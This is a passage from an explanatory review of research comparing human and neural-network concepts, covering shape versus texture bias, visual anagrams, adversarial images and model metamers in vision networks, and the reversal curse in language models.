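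Some of the loss under shuffling came from the borders between tiles rather than from the disruption of shape. In a control experiment, the researchers drew the borders of a shuffled 8 by 8 grid onto unshuffled images. With the lines alone, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% and ConvNeXtV2 scored 91%. With actual shuffling, they scored 7% and 35%.

The scoring rule also made the newer networks look less human, because it counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When the researchers instead accepted the category with the highest probability, ConvNeXtV2 scored 75% without local shape, close to the human score, while the standard ResNet-50 rose only to 36%. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

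Kim and colleagues instead built a new set of 6,000 images that present each cue in a purer form. Half of its 20 categories are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as brain coral. They scored a network by where the right label came in its full ranking of answers, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old conflict images and 0.49, almost exactly balanced, on the new ones. This shows that the network can recognise both kinds of cue when they are clear, but not which it would follow if two equally clear cues conflicted.

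### Recognising a whole shape

"Shape" can mean the curve of an ear or the arrangement of an entire animal. The shuffling experiment suggests that people often don't need the arrangement, since they kept 97% of their accuracy when the pieces were large, but they can use it when no other cue helps. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can do the same in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

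One study used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a network can't tell them apart by counting local features. A network scored a point only if it put both pictures in a pair into the correct categories, out of nine. Random guessing would do this about once in 81 tries.

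ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7% of the pairs. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them, scored 23.6% after ordinary training on labels. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with text, scored 77.8%, and the best networks came close to people. SigLIP and the ordinary transformer were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%), so ImageNet accuracy could not have predicted this difference.

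Training on stylised pictures greatly raises shape bias, but it made little or no difference to results on this test. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture without learning to recognise whole shapes. This weakens the earlier claim that stylised training gave networks a human-like representation of shape.

Doshi and colleagues then compared the networks' internal activity for different pairs of images. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with text, images made from the same pieces produced the most similar activity. By the last layers, two wolves made from different pieces produced more similar activity than a wolf and an elephant made from the same ones. In ResNet-50, shared pieces affected similarity more than shared category did, even in the final layer. This is better evidence that the networks represent different things than a wrong label would be, though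 all the pictures were in one painted style.

### Shape bias in newer models

A vision-language model is a chatbot that can take images as input. Most pass the output of an image network, or encoder, to a language model. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested a range of these models on the original conflict images. Average shape bias was 61.6% when the models chose from a list of categories and 63.9% when they wrote a short caption. Both averages are far above ResNet-50's 22% but well below the 96% for people.

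Much of the improvement was already present in the encoders. The most common one, a version of CLIP, had a shape bias of about 60% by itself. Among the encoders that the researchers compared with their full models, adding a language model lowered shape bias by as much as 9.5 points and raised it by as much as 7.4. The language model seems to sharpen the choice between shape and texture. The encoder's output held information about both, but in the three models the researchers could check, almost all the probability in the final answer nearly always went to one of them.

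By changing only the prompt, the researchers also moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. Instructions shift people's shape bias too, which fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues asked participants to ignore the shape and name the texture. Some of what looks like a difference in vision may therefore be a difference in how the observer understands the question, as when some people call Michelangelo's *David* a man and others call it marble.

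The models in this study, which included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. But later work on encoders points in the same direction. Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP consistently preferred shape on their new images, although it had shown no clear preference on the old conflict images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard encoders still relied mostly on texture on a small set of conflict images, and that encoders trained with language guidance shifted towards shape.

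Language can't be the whole explanation. DINOv2, a family of networks trained on images without labels or captions, also relied more on shape than texture in the tests by Kim and colleagues, and was among the best at the anagrams. CLIP and DINOv2 both learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, and neither was trained to sort them into a fixed list of categories. Either difference from ImageNet training could be responsible, and these comparisons don't separate the two.

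### Whether different cues make a different concept

How much of the 2018 gap remains depends on the measure. Vision-language models close a little over half of it on the original conflict images. When local shape is disrupted, CLIP keeps as much of its accuracy as people do, and the best networks nearly match people on the anagrams. People and networks still differ mostly in which cue they follow when two cues disagree, and the conflict images probably exaggerate that difference. The large gap was between people and networks trained in a particular way on ImageNet, which fits the reply that such classifiers were an immature stage.

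Two observers can use different cues and still share a concept. One birdwatcher may recognise robins by their song and another by their plumage, but they have the same concept of a robin because each treats the cue as a sign of the bird and would accept correction from the other. Networks, too, learn to use whatever cues help with their task. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture depended heavily on colour in medical images and on texture in satellite images, where texture largely defines a farm or a residential district.

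An image classifier does nothing with "robin" except attach the label. Unlike a birdwatcher, it has no other beliefs about robins that could correct a misleading cue, so the cues it uses come close to being its whole concept. Using different cues from ours matters to the extent that it changes which things get the label. The cat with elephant skin is a poor test of this, because no such animal exists and the human concept of a cat doesn't clearly settle what to call it. The anagrams are a better test because each picture has a correct answer that people can see. ResNet-50 failed on five pairs in six, and its internal activity grouped the pictures by their pieces. Its category of wolves differed from ours in depending too little on how a wolf's parts fit together.

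SigLIP's success shows that this was not a general fact about neural networks. It doesn't show that SigLIP has the human concept, because two systems can have the same shape bias and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones.

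## Adversarial images, metamers and what networks treat as the same

Having the concept of a dog means ignoring some differences between pictures, such as the lighting, and noticing others. Researchers use two kinds of image to test whether a network ignores the same differences as people. An adversarial image looks unchanged to people but changes the network's answer, as with the panda that a network labelled a gibbon. A metamer is an image that researchers build to produce the same activity inside a network as a natural image does, so the network treats the two as the same, although people may not.

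A network can pass the adversarial test and fail the metamer test, or the reverse. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, explain this with sets of images. For any photograph of a dog, there is a set of images that people can't distinguish from it, and another set that produces the same activity in the network. A network withstands adversarial images if it labels everything in the first set "dog". It passes the metamer test if people see a dog in everything in the second set. For example, a network could keep the label "dog" through every change too small for people to notice and still respond to a patch of static as it does to the dog.

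### Faint patterns that predict the label

Many researchers used to regard adversarial images as aberrations, caused by the geometry of spaces with many dimensions or by chance fluctuations in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they come from real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any calculation that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two categories, and write the correct label y as +1 or −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

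E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over images x and their labels. The feature is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ to each image, within a fixed limit:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature of the useful kind meets the first condition and fails the second.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose one measurement averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A second averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the second is right about 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the first. After rescaling, the usefulness of the first is 0.71 and that of the second is 0.89. If an adversary can shift each measurement by up to 0.2, the usefulness of the first drops only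 to 0.57, but that of the second drops to −0.89, which means it usually indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a network for using the second measurement.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled to people. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a reduced version of ImageNet. The experiment had five steps:

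1. They trained a network in the ordinary way.
2. They picked a target category for each training photograph.
3. They altered the photograph, by too little for people to notice much difference, so that the network put it in the target category.
4. They gave the altered photograph the target category as its label. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

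If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats from them. In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the target category at random, so what people could see in a picture had almost no relation to its label. In the other version, the target depended on the original category, so all dogs might be labeled "cat".

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from reduced ImageNet |
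|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is more surprising, even though the accuracy is lower. A network that learned only what people can see in those pictures would label real dogs as cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The new network must have learned partly from the faint alterations, although the visible features also predicted its training labels.

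The team also ran the experiment in reverse. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which alters images during training and teaches the network to give the original label anyway. They rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the features that this network used. A new network trained on the rebuilt photographs in the ordinary way was much harder to fool than usual, so its robustness came from the data rather than the training procedure.

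Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks use real patterns that people do not perceive. They add that if a network depends on such patterns, an explanation of its decisions that makes sense to people will leave out some of the reasons.

This is good evidence that people and networks can use different cues, but part of the difference may come from the input, as with the black-and-white camera. Human eyes may blur these patterns away before the brain can use them, and we can't tell from the relabelling experiment whether people would ignore the patterns if they could see them.

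### Errors peculiar to one network

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) was the main reply. Nakkiran searched for alterations that would fool one network but have no effect on ten others of the same design. These alterations fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on how he measured their size, compared with 52.1% or 82.5% for ordinary alterations.

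Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with his special alterations, giving each category the label of the next one. The new network classified under 3% of ordinary photographs correctly. When scored against the shifted labels, it was right more than 70% of the time, because it had learned to associate the visible features with those labels. The alterations evidently contained nothing useful about the target categories.

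He also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no faint patterns. Each of his images was completely black or white, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and one label in ten was wrong. Brightness alone is enough to classify them, and a network that stopped training early was robust. With further training, the network also fitted the wrong labels, and then a tiny change could flip its answer on almost any image.

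Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial images come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's alterations neither fool other networks nor teach them anything. Their account predicts this, since it holds that an alteration fools several networks because it changes a pattern they have all learned. In one of their experiments, network designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often by the original alterations. Both kinds of adversarial image therefore exist, and Nakkiran concludes that which kind you find depends on how you look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the blind spots of one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

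Two other replies concern how much of the relabelling result comes from invisible patterns. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random targets. Such traces can't explain the result for fixed targets, where robust features point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still learned to classify ordinary test images. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from errors. If a second network can learn about the categories from a first network's mistakes, those mistakes may account for some of the accuracy in the table.

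The size of the effect also varies. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with the usual alterations and shifted labels, the new networks scored 23.7% and 33.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, below the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. The network that scored 23.7% followed the visible features more often than the faint ones. These replies do not refute the claim that networks learn some useful patterns that people miss, but the accuracy scores are a poor measure of how much networks normally depend on those patterns.

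### Whether people can see what a network sees

If networks respond to patterns that people can't perceive, people should be unable to guess how a network will label a strange image. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, mostly with "fooling" images, which look like abstract patterns or television static to people but which a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images, each with two labels: the network's label and a label taken at random from another image. They picked the network's label 74% of the time.

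Later experiments made the task harder by asking people to distinguish the network's first choice from its second, such as "bagel" from "pretzel" for a round golden blob, or to pick from all 48 labels at once. Other experiments used altered photographs and handwritten digits. In nearly every case, most people did better than chance. Results were similar whether people were told to think like a machine or simply to say what the picture was. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to a network's errors than people had assumed.

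Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and found much weaker agreement. Zhou and Firestone had mainly reported the share of people who beat chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, chance is one match, so anyone who matched the network twice counted as agreeing with it, despite disagreeing on the other 46 images. By this measure, a group of blindfolded people would show 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated how often the average person gave the network's answer.

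| What people chose between | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels, guessing the network's choice | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| All 48 labels, saying what the picture was | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight images of static, to match a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Nine possible misreadings of a digit | 16.0% | 11.1% |
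| Two labels for a photograph with a small altered patch | 73.5% | 50% |
| Two labels for an altered 3D object | 59.6% | 50% |

With all 48 labels available, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on as many as half of the images. Agreement also varied widely between images. The image that the network labelled "chainlink fence" did look like a chainlink fence, but on 21 of the 48 images agreement was no better than chance.

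Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from a colour or a curve. For example, the network classified an image containing a bright orange curve as a volcano. People choosing between "volcano" and a few random labels may pick "volcano" because nothing else on the list is orange. The researchers therefore offered alternatives that shared this feature, in this case a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Over ten such images, agreement with the network was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% for people who saw the same images with random alternatives.

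Changing the images had an equally large effect. For the same ten categories, people did well with the fooling image that best resembled each category and worse than chance with the one that resembled it least, although the network had labelled both confidently. The researchers also found it easy to make new images that fooled networks trained on ImageNet but produced no agreement between people and the networks.

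The network's confidence may exaggerate this contrast. A network converts its scores into probabilities with a formula that can turn a modest lead into near certainty. Zhou and Firestone point out that if we treated people's choices as votes and put them through a similar formula, people might look just as confident. This argument applies where the network's label is also the most popular human choice, as it was for six of the eight images of static. But when people chose from 48 labels, their favourite differed from the network's for at least three quarters of the images. The formula can't explain that disagreement, because it doesn't change which label ranks first.

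People and networks therefore seem to use some of the same cues in fooling images, such as colour and repeated shapes. These cues let people narrow down the possible labels, but the network uses something more to settle on one. The images are a harsh test because they depict nothing, yet the network had to assign each one a label.

Small changes to ordinary photographs can affect people as well. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, cite one study in which subtle changes designed with adversarially trained networks made people worse at recognising objects, and another in which such changes made people better at it. These networks rely less on fragile features, so changes designed with them tend to add or remove something meaningful. The two studies suggest that people and these networks are sensitive to some of the same small changes. They are weaker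 evidence that people respond to the faint patterns in the relabelling experiment, because those patterns came from networks with ordinary training.

### Images with the same internal activity

Human vision has metamers too. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, because the eye has only three kinds of colour sensor and both mixtures affect each kind in the same way. Scientists learned from such pairs what the eye discards, long before anyone could record from the sensors. Feather and colleagues applied the same idea to networks, where researchers can read all the activity directly.

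They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the activity that a natural image or sound produces at one stage of the network and A′ is the activity that the adjusted noise produces there. After 24,000 adjustments, they kept the result only if its activity matched the original far more closely than random pairs of training examples matched each other, and if the network gave both the same label. Each stage of these networks depends only on the one before, so a match at one stage guarantees a match at every later one.

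The researchers then asked people to recognise the metamers rather than judge whether they looked identical to the originals, since a person may notice differences that don't affect what the object is. In the vision experiments, people saw an image for 300 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. In the hearing experiments, they listened to a two-second clip of speech and typed the word in the middle, with 793 possible answers. People got about 89% of natural images and 86% of natural clips right in earlier laboratory tests, and the online participants did about as well or better.

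Metamers from the early stages of most networks closely resembled the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition then declined from stage to stage. In all ten standard vision networks, it was close to chance at the last stages, or about one correct answer in 16. Many of these images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The two speech networks gave the same result, with late metamers that sounded like noise. Yet the networks labelled the metamers as accurately as the originals.

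Several obvious explanations do not account for the result. Five of the vision networks were trained on much larger sets of images, but metamers from their late layers were no easier to recognise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were little easier. Training on stylised pictures, which reduces texture bias, made no difference. A poor match does not explain the result either, because the network's responses to metamers and originals usually had a correlation close to 1.

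Adversarial training made metamers from every vision network tested easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size had no such effect. It also helped with most of the speech networks, and helped more when the training altered a representation of the sound that imitates the output of the ear, rather than the raw sound wave. For every network, people still recognised metamers from late layers much less well than natural images and sounds.

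How hard a network is to fool is only weakly linked to how human-like its invariances are. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the networks' metamers was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally hard to fool. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. People found the first network's metamers much easier to recognise, though mostly at the middle stages. How well a network predicts brain activity was no better a guide to how recognisable its metamers were.

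Tausani and colleagues found a further limit to adversarial training. They searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference at one stage of a network but still strongly activate a chosen category in the final layer. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while doing so at a middle stage changed texture and colour, and at a late stage changed properties such as the object's pose. When 25 people classified the images, they recognised those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more easily than those from an ordinary one. But this advantage was smaller for images made to differ at deeper stages, so the training seems to have made the network more like people mainly in which simpler features it ignores. Their method used an image generator that favours natural-looking pictures, so it explores different images from those of Feather and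 colleagues.

### How much a metamer reveals about a concept

Unlike ordinary errors, metamers can't be explained by the restricted list of labels or by poor human eyesight. The network's internal activity, not just its answer, is the same for the noise as for a picture of a dog, and people see the noise clearly but still find no dog in it. If a network's category includes everything that produces the same activity as a dog, it covers far more than the human category does.

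However, these images are unlike anything in the networks' training data. Feather and colleagues note that many different calculations fit the same training data, so systems that agree on natural images can be expected to disagree on artificial ones. A network that never has to distinguish dogs from static can discard the information that would separate them. It may still classify every real photograph of a dog correctly, so the difference would go unnoticed unless somebody tested for it. This matters most for methods that search for extreme inputs, because they can find differences that ordinary use would not reveal.

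The brain may also keep information that these networks discard, which Feather and colleagues suggest as one explanation for their results. For example, it could represent an object's identity separately from its pose, and so recognise a dog from any angle without treating all the angles as the same. If this explanation is right, the networks differ from people in how they achieve stable recognition, and training them on several tasks at once might reduce the difference.

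Another objection is that people might have strange metamers of their own. If scientists could build an image to match the activity deep inside one person's brain, it might look like noise to everybody else. Nobody can do this yet, because it would require full access to the brain's responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design removed many of the networks' oddities, so a system can recognise objects without so many of them. This makes it plausible, though not certain, that people have fewer.

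Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, have begun to measure human metamers directly, though only for how images look. Their program changes a photograph in a chosen direction, and a person reports whether they can tell it from the original. Their answer determines the size of the next change. The directions come from texture-like statistics at different layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. People were less sensitive to changes in the features of early layers than in those of late ones, which the researchers interpret as a worse match between people and the network in early processing. Feather and colleagues, by contrast, found the greatest divergence at late stages. Both results can be right, because noticing a small difference in appearance is a different task from naming an object.

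### What several networks have in common

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50 were generally as unrecognisable to the other networks as they were to people. Across all the networks and stages, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks recognised. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Much of the apparent gap between people and machines is therefore specific to individual networks.

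Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, reasoned that an image matching the activity of several networks could not depend on the oddities of any single one. They adjusted an image to fit one network for ten steps, then the next, cycling through the group for 40,000 steps. With a group of four ordinary convolutional networks, the late metamers were recognisable, and with adversarially trained networks they were clearer still. Other networks gave late metamers the right label 41.9% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most previous experiments.

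"Recognisable" here means recognisable to about 25 other networks. Lukas and colleagues did not report an experiment with human participants, and relied on the earlier finding that people and networks tend to recognise the same metamers. That correlation makes it likely that people would recognise these images better too, but someone still needs to test it.

The result supports the idea that features peculiar to one network explain much of the strangeness of its metamers, but it is not conclusive, because each additional network adds requirements on the image. With enough requirements, only the original photograph would meet them all, whatever the networks had learned. The method worked less well with transformers. Groups of ordinary transformers did not produce recognisable late metamers, and adversarially trained ones produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to classify.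 What a group of networks has in common seems to depend partly on their design.

Many networks can share a feature that people lack. The faint patterns in the relabelling experiment help explain why the same alteration fools separately trained networks, but people do not appear to use those patterns. Comparing networks with each other can show which features are peculiar to one network, but identifying which of the shared features are human requires comparing networks with people.

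## The reversal curse and whether a fact is stored around one concept

Metamers test whether a network and a person group the same images together. The failure with Tom Cruise's mother raises the related question of whether language models store a fact about two people or only a tendency to continue one string of words with another.

Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse: a model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

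### Learning invented facts in one order

A model may have read real facts in both orders, so Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about these people, meaning they continued its training on that text. For 30 of the facts the description always came first, and for another 30 the name did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements work both ways. They then asked questions in wordings the model had not seen.

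| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The figure of 50% is lower partly because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name.

Training may make the right name slightly more probable even if the model still fails to produce it. To check, the team used facts the model had seen in training with the name first, gave it the description, and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. None of the twelve runs showed a significant difference, and in eleven of them the random name was slightly more probable on average.

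Meta's Llama-1 models failed in the same way, and training a small GPT-3 on more facts did not help. Berglund and colleagues also cite separate research that estimated which training texts most influenced a model's predictions. Texts that mentioned two things in the same order as the test had far more influence than texts that mentioned them in the opposite order, which suggests that the problem affects a model's original training as well as fine-tuning.

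The evidence from real families is less direct. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. But the Llama-1 models had no such training, and they were still much better at naming the parent than the child.

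Models can reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the reversal curse is a limit on stored knowledge and does not mean that they fail to grasp identity. GPT-3 models of every size reversed such facts almost perfectly when given three worked examples. But small models may be unable to reverse even a fact in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a model from 2019, strongly preferred the wrong name when it had to reverse a statement about a father and son in its prompt.

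Berglund and colleagues are cautious about calling the result a failure of logic, because language models learn to predict what people write rather than what is true. However, people who write "A is B" often write "B is A" as well. A good learner that read the first statement would therefore raise the probability of the second, but GPT-3 did not.

### Why a training step on "A is B" can leave B unchanged

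Training a model to continue "Tom Cruise's mother is" with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" changes how the model processes Cruise's name. It would make sense to change how it processes Pfeiffer's name too, but training only computes the changes that would have improved this one prediction, and Pfeiffer's name was not in the text the model read before making it. Berglund and colleagues call such an update "myopic".

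Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work this out for a model with a single layer. Let Y(A→B) be the number the model stores for how strongly reading A supports predicting B. Training on a text where B follows A reduces the loss L = −log p(B), where p(B) is the probability the model gives to B. The slopes of this loss are

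∂L/∂Y(A→B) = −w · (1 − p(B))

∂L/∂Y(B→C) = 0, for every token C

where w is the share of its attention that the model gives to A. The top slope is negative, so a training step raises Y(A→B). The bottom one is zero because B does not occur in the text before the prediction. The reverse question depends on Y(B→A), which is one of the numbers that stay exactly as they were. In the simplest case, with texts of just two tokens, the probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B remains at one divided by the size of the vocabulary.

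This matches the flat probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured. But a large model does not keep a separate number for every pair of tokens. It uses the same weights for many inputs, so a training step on "A is B" will change how it handles B in some way. The proof explains why nothing makes that change help the model recall A from B, but it leaves open whether a deeper network could learn to reverse facts in general.

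### When each person has one embedding

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found conditions under which a network can overcome the reversal curse. They link the curse to the binding problem in cognitive science, the question of how a brain or a network combines information spread throughout it into one percept or one piece of knowledge. Their experiments used transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. They began by doing the binding for the network, giving each person a single embedding, a list of numbers that stood for that person, so the network never had to read a name.

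Wang and Sun trained networks on facts about one group of people in both directions, such as that A is B's wife and that B is A's husband. The networks learned facts about a second group in only one direction and were then tested on the other. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the network always ranks the correct answer first. Networks with between 1 and 18 layers scored from 0.81 to 0.975, with ordinary training and no reversed copies of the test facts. Transformers that predict from left to right can therefore learn reversal.

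Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten people sharing each token. Transformers with ordinary training got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, whatever their depth.

One cause they propose is inconsistency. When a model reads "Mary Stone", its lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of a person. Before it produces that name as an answer, its upper layers hold a representation of the person to be named. Ordinary training doesn't force the two representations to match. If they differ, the model stores "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" with the representation it uses to produce her name, and can't retrieve the fact when a question mentions her. With a single embedding, the network used the same list of numbers for her in both roles.

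The other proposed cause is entanglement, where learning about one person disturbs what the network has learned about another. Suppose a layer builds the representations of two people, a and b, by adding up the same set of columns v₁, v₂ and so on, in different amounts:

a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

Training cannot change a and b directly. It can only change the columns. Let g_a and g_b be the slopes of the loss with respect to a and b, so that the best small change to a would point along −g_a. Because column vᵢ contributes to both people, its own slope is αᵢg_a + βᵢg_b. A training step of size η therefore changes it by

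Δvᵢ = −η(αᵢg_a + βᵢg_b)

If the amounts αᵢ and βᵢ stay fixed, adding up the changes gives

Δa = Σ αᵢΔvᵢ = −η(‖α‖²g_a + (α·β)g_b)

Δb = Σ βᵢΔvᵢ = −η(‖β‖²g_b + (α·β)g_a)

The term α·β, the sum of the products αᵢβᵢ, measures how much the two patterns overlap. Unless it is zero, each person's representation moves partly in the direction meant for the other. For example, suppose Mary Stone uses columns 1 and 2, Mary Jones uses columns 2 and 3, and all the amounts are 1. Then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so the change to Mary Stone is two parts in her own direction and one part in Mary Jones's. Overlap can be useful when two things are alike, but here it comes from the spelling of their names.

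To test these explanations, Wang and Sun trained the network to predict a representation of the next person instead of the tokens of a name, which was meant to make the two roles consistent. The network began to reverse facts, but it did worse with more layers and when more people shared each name token, as entanglement predicts. They then replaced the part of the network that recognises names with a memory layer, which keeps the storage for different names almost separate. This raised accuracy a great deal, whereas widening the ordinary layers to about the same number of parameters helped only a little. Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, so inconsistency seems to be the bigger obstacle.

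The same ability let their network combine stored facts. If it has learned that X is 5, Y is 3, and X plus Y equals Z, it can retrieve 5 and 3 and add them, but attaching the result to Z requires a reversal. On large puzzles of this kind, the modified network beat two strong reasoning models of the time, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts.

These experiments are good evidence that one representation per person is enough for reversal in a small artificial world. They are weaker evidence about why GPT-4 failed, and Wang and Sun present their explanation of that failure as a conjecture. Their remedies also relied on knowing in advance where the network represents each person and that every person has exactly one name. They say the memory layer would hinder learning that two names belong to the same person.

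### Reversal without a single stored fact

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that a network can learn to reverse facts without storing each one around a single concept. If so, fixing the reversal curse does not show that the network has formed such concepts. The paper studies masked training, which hides some of the words in a text and teaches the network to fill them in. In one version, the network reads in both directions and fills each gap using the words on either side. In another, a left-to-right network reads a copy of the text with gaps and then learns to predict the full text.

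The networks learned some facts in both directions and the test facts in only one. With ordinary left-to-right training, their accuracy on reverse questions was near 0%. The last column of the table gives the results when the researchers never hid the first item in a statement, which is the answer to the reverse question.

| Facts | Two-way network | Left-to-right network with masked copies | Masked training that never hides the first item |
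|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two middle columns don't compare the training methods fairly, because the networks also differ in size. For the nonsense words and the celebrities, the two-way network was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the left-to-right one was a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The drop to zero is more informative. A network can answer "who directed this film?" only if its training has at some point made it predict the director from the film. Masked training seems to work by training the network to predict in the missing direction, so its success doesn't require a deeper understanding of the fact.

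Coda-Forno and colleagues then recorded the networks' internal activity for 20 facts, at the point where the network gives its answer, and measured how far apart the patterns were for each fact and its reverse. In both kinds of network the two patterns were far apart, and in the two-way network the reverse was about as distant as an unrelated fact.

A regular step, like the one from "man" to "king", could still connect the patterns for a fact and its reversal even if they are far apart. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the pattern for each reversed fact from the pattern for the original, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. In the left-to-right network, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the two-way network, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about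 the same first item. The researchers conclude that both networks store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

The probe could only detect linear structure, meaning a step that is roughly the same for every fact, and Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated mapping might exist. They also measured activity at the point of answering, when the network is preparing to output "Daphne Barrington" in one case and the name of a film in the other, so the activity should differ even if both answers came from one stored fact. They would still expect a shared fact to make the two patterns more similar than patterns for unrelated facts. The distances suggest that the left-to-right network organises its facts more by subject, while the probe suggests that the two-way network does. The drop to zero is therefore firmer evidence than the geometry.

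### Masked diffusion models

LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, which start with a text made entirely of gaps and fill them in over several steps. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on facts about parents and children stated in one direction, it correctly answered 44% to 48% of the reverse questions. Qwen 3.5, a recent left-to-right model with 4 billion parameters, learned at least 99% of the same facts in the forward direction but correctly answered 1% to 3% in reverse.

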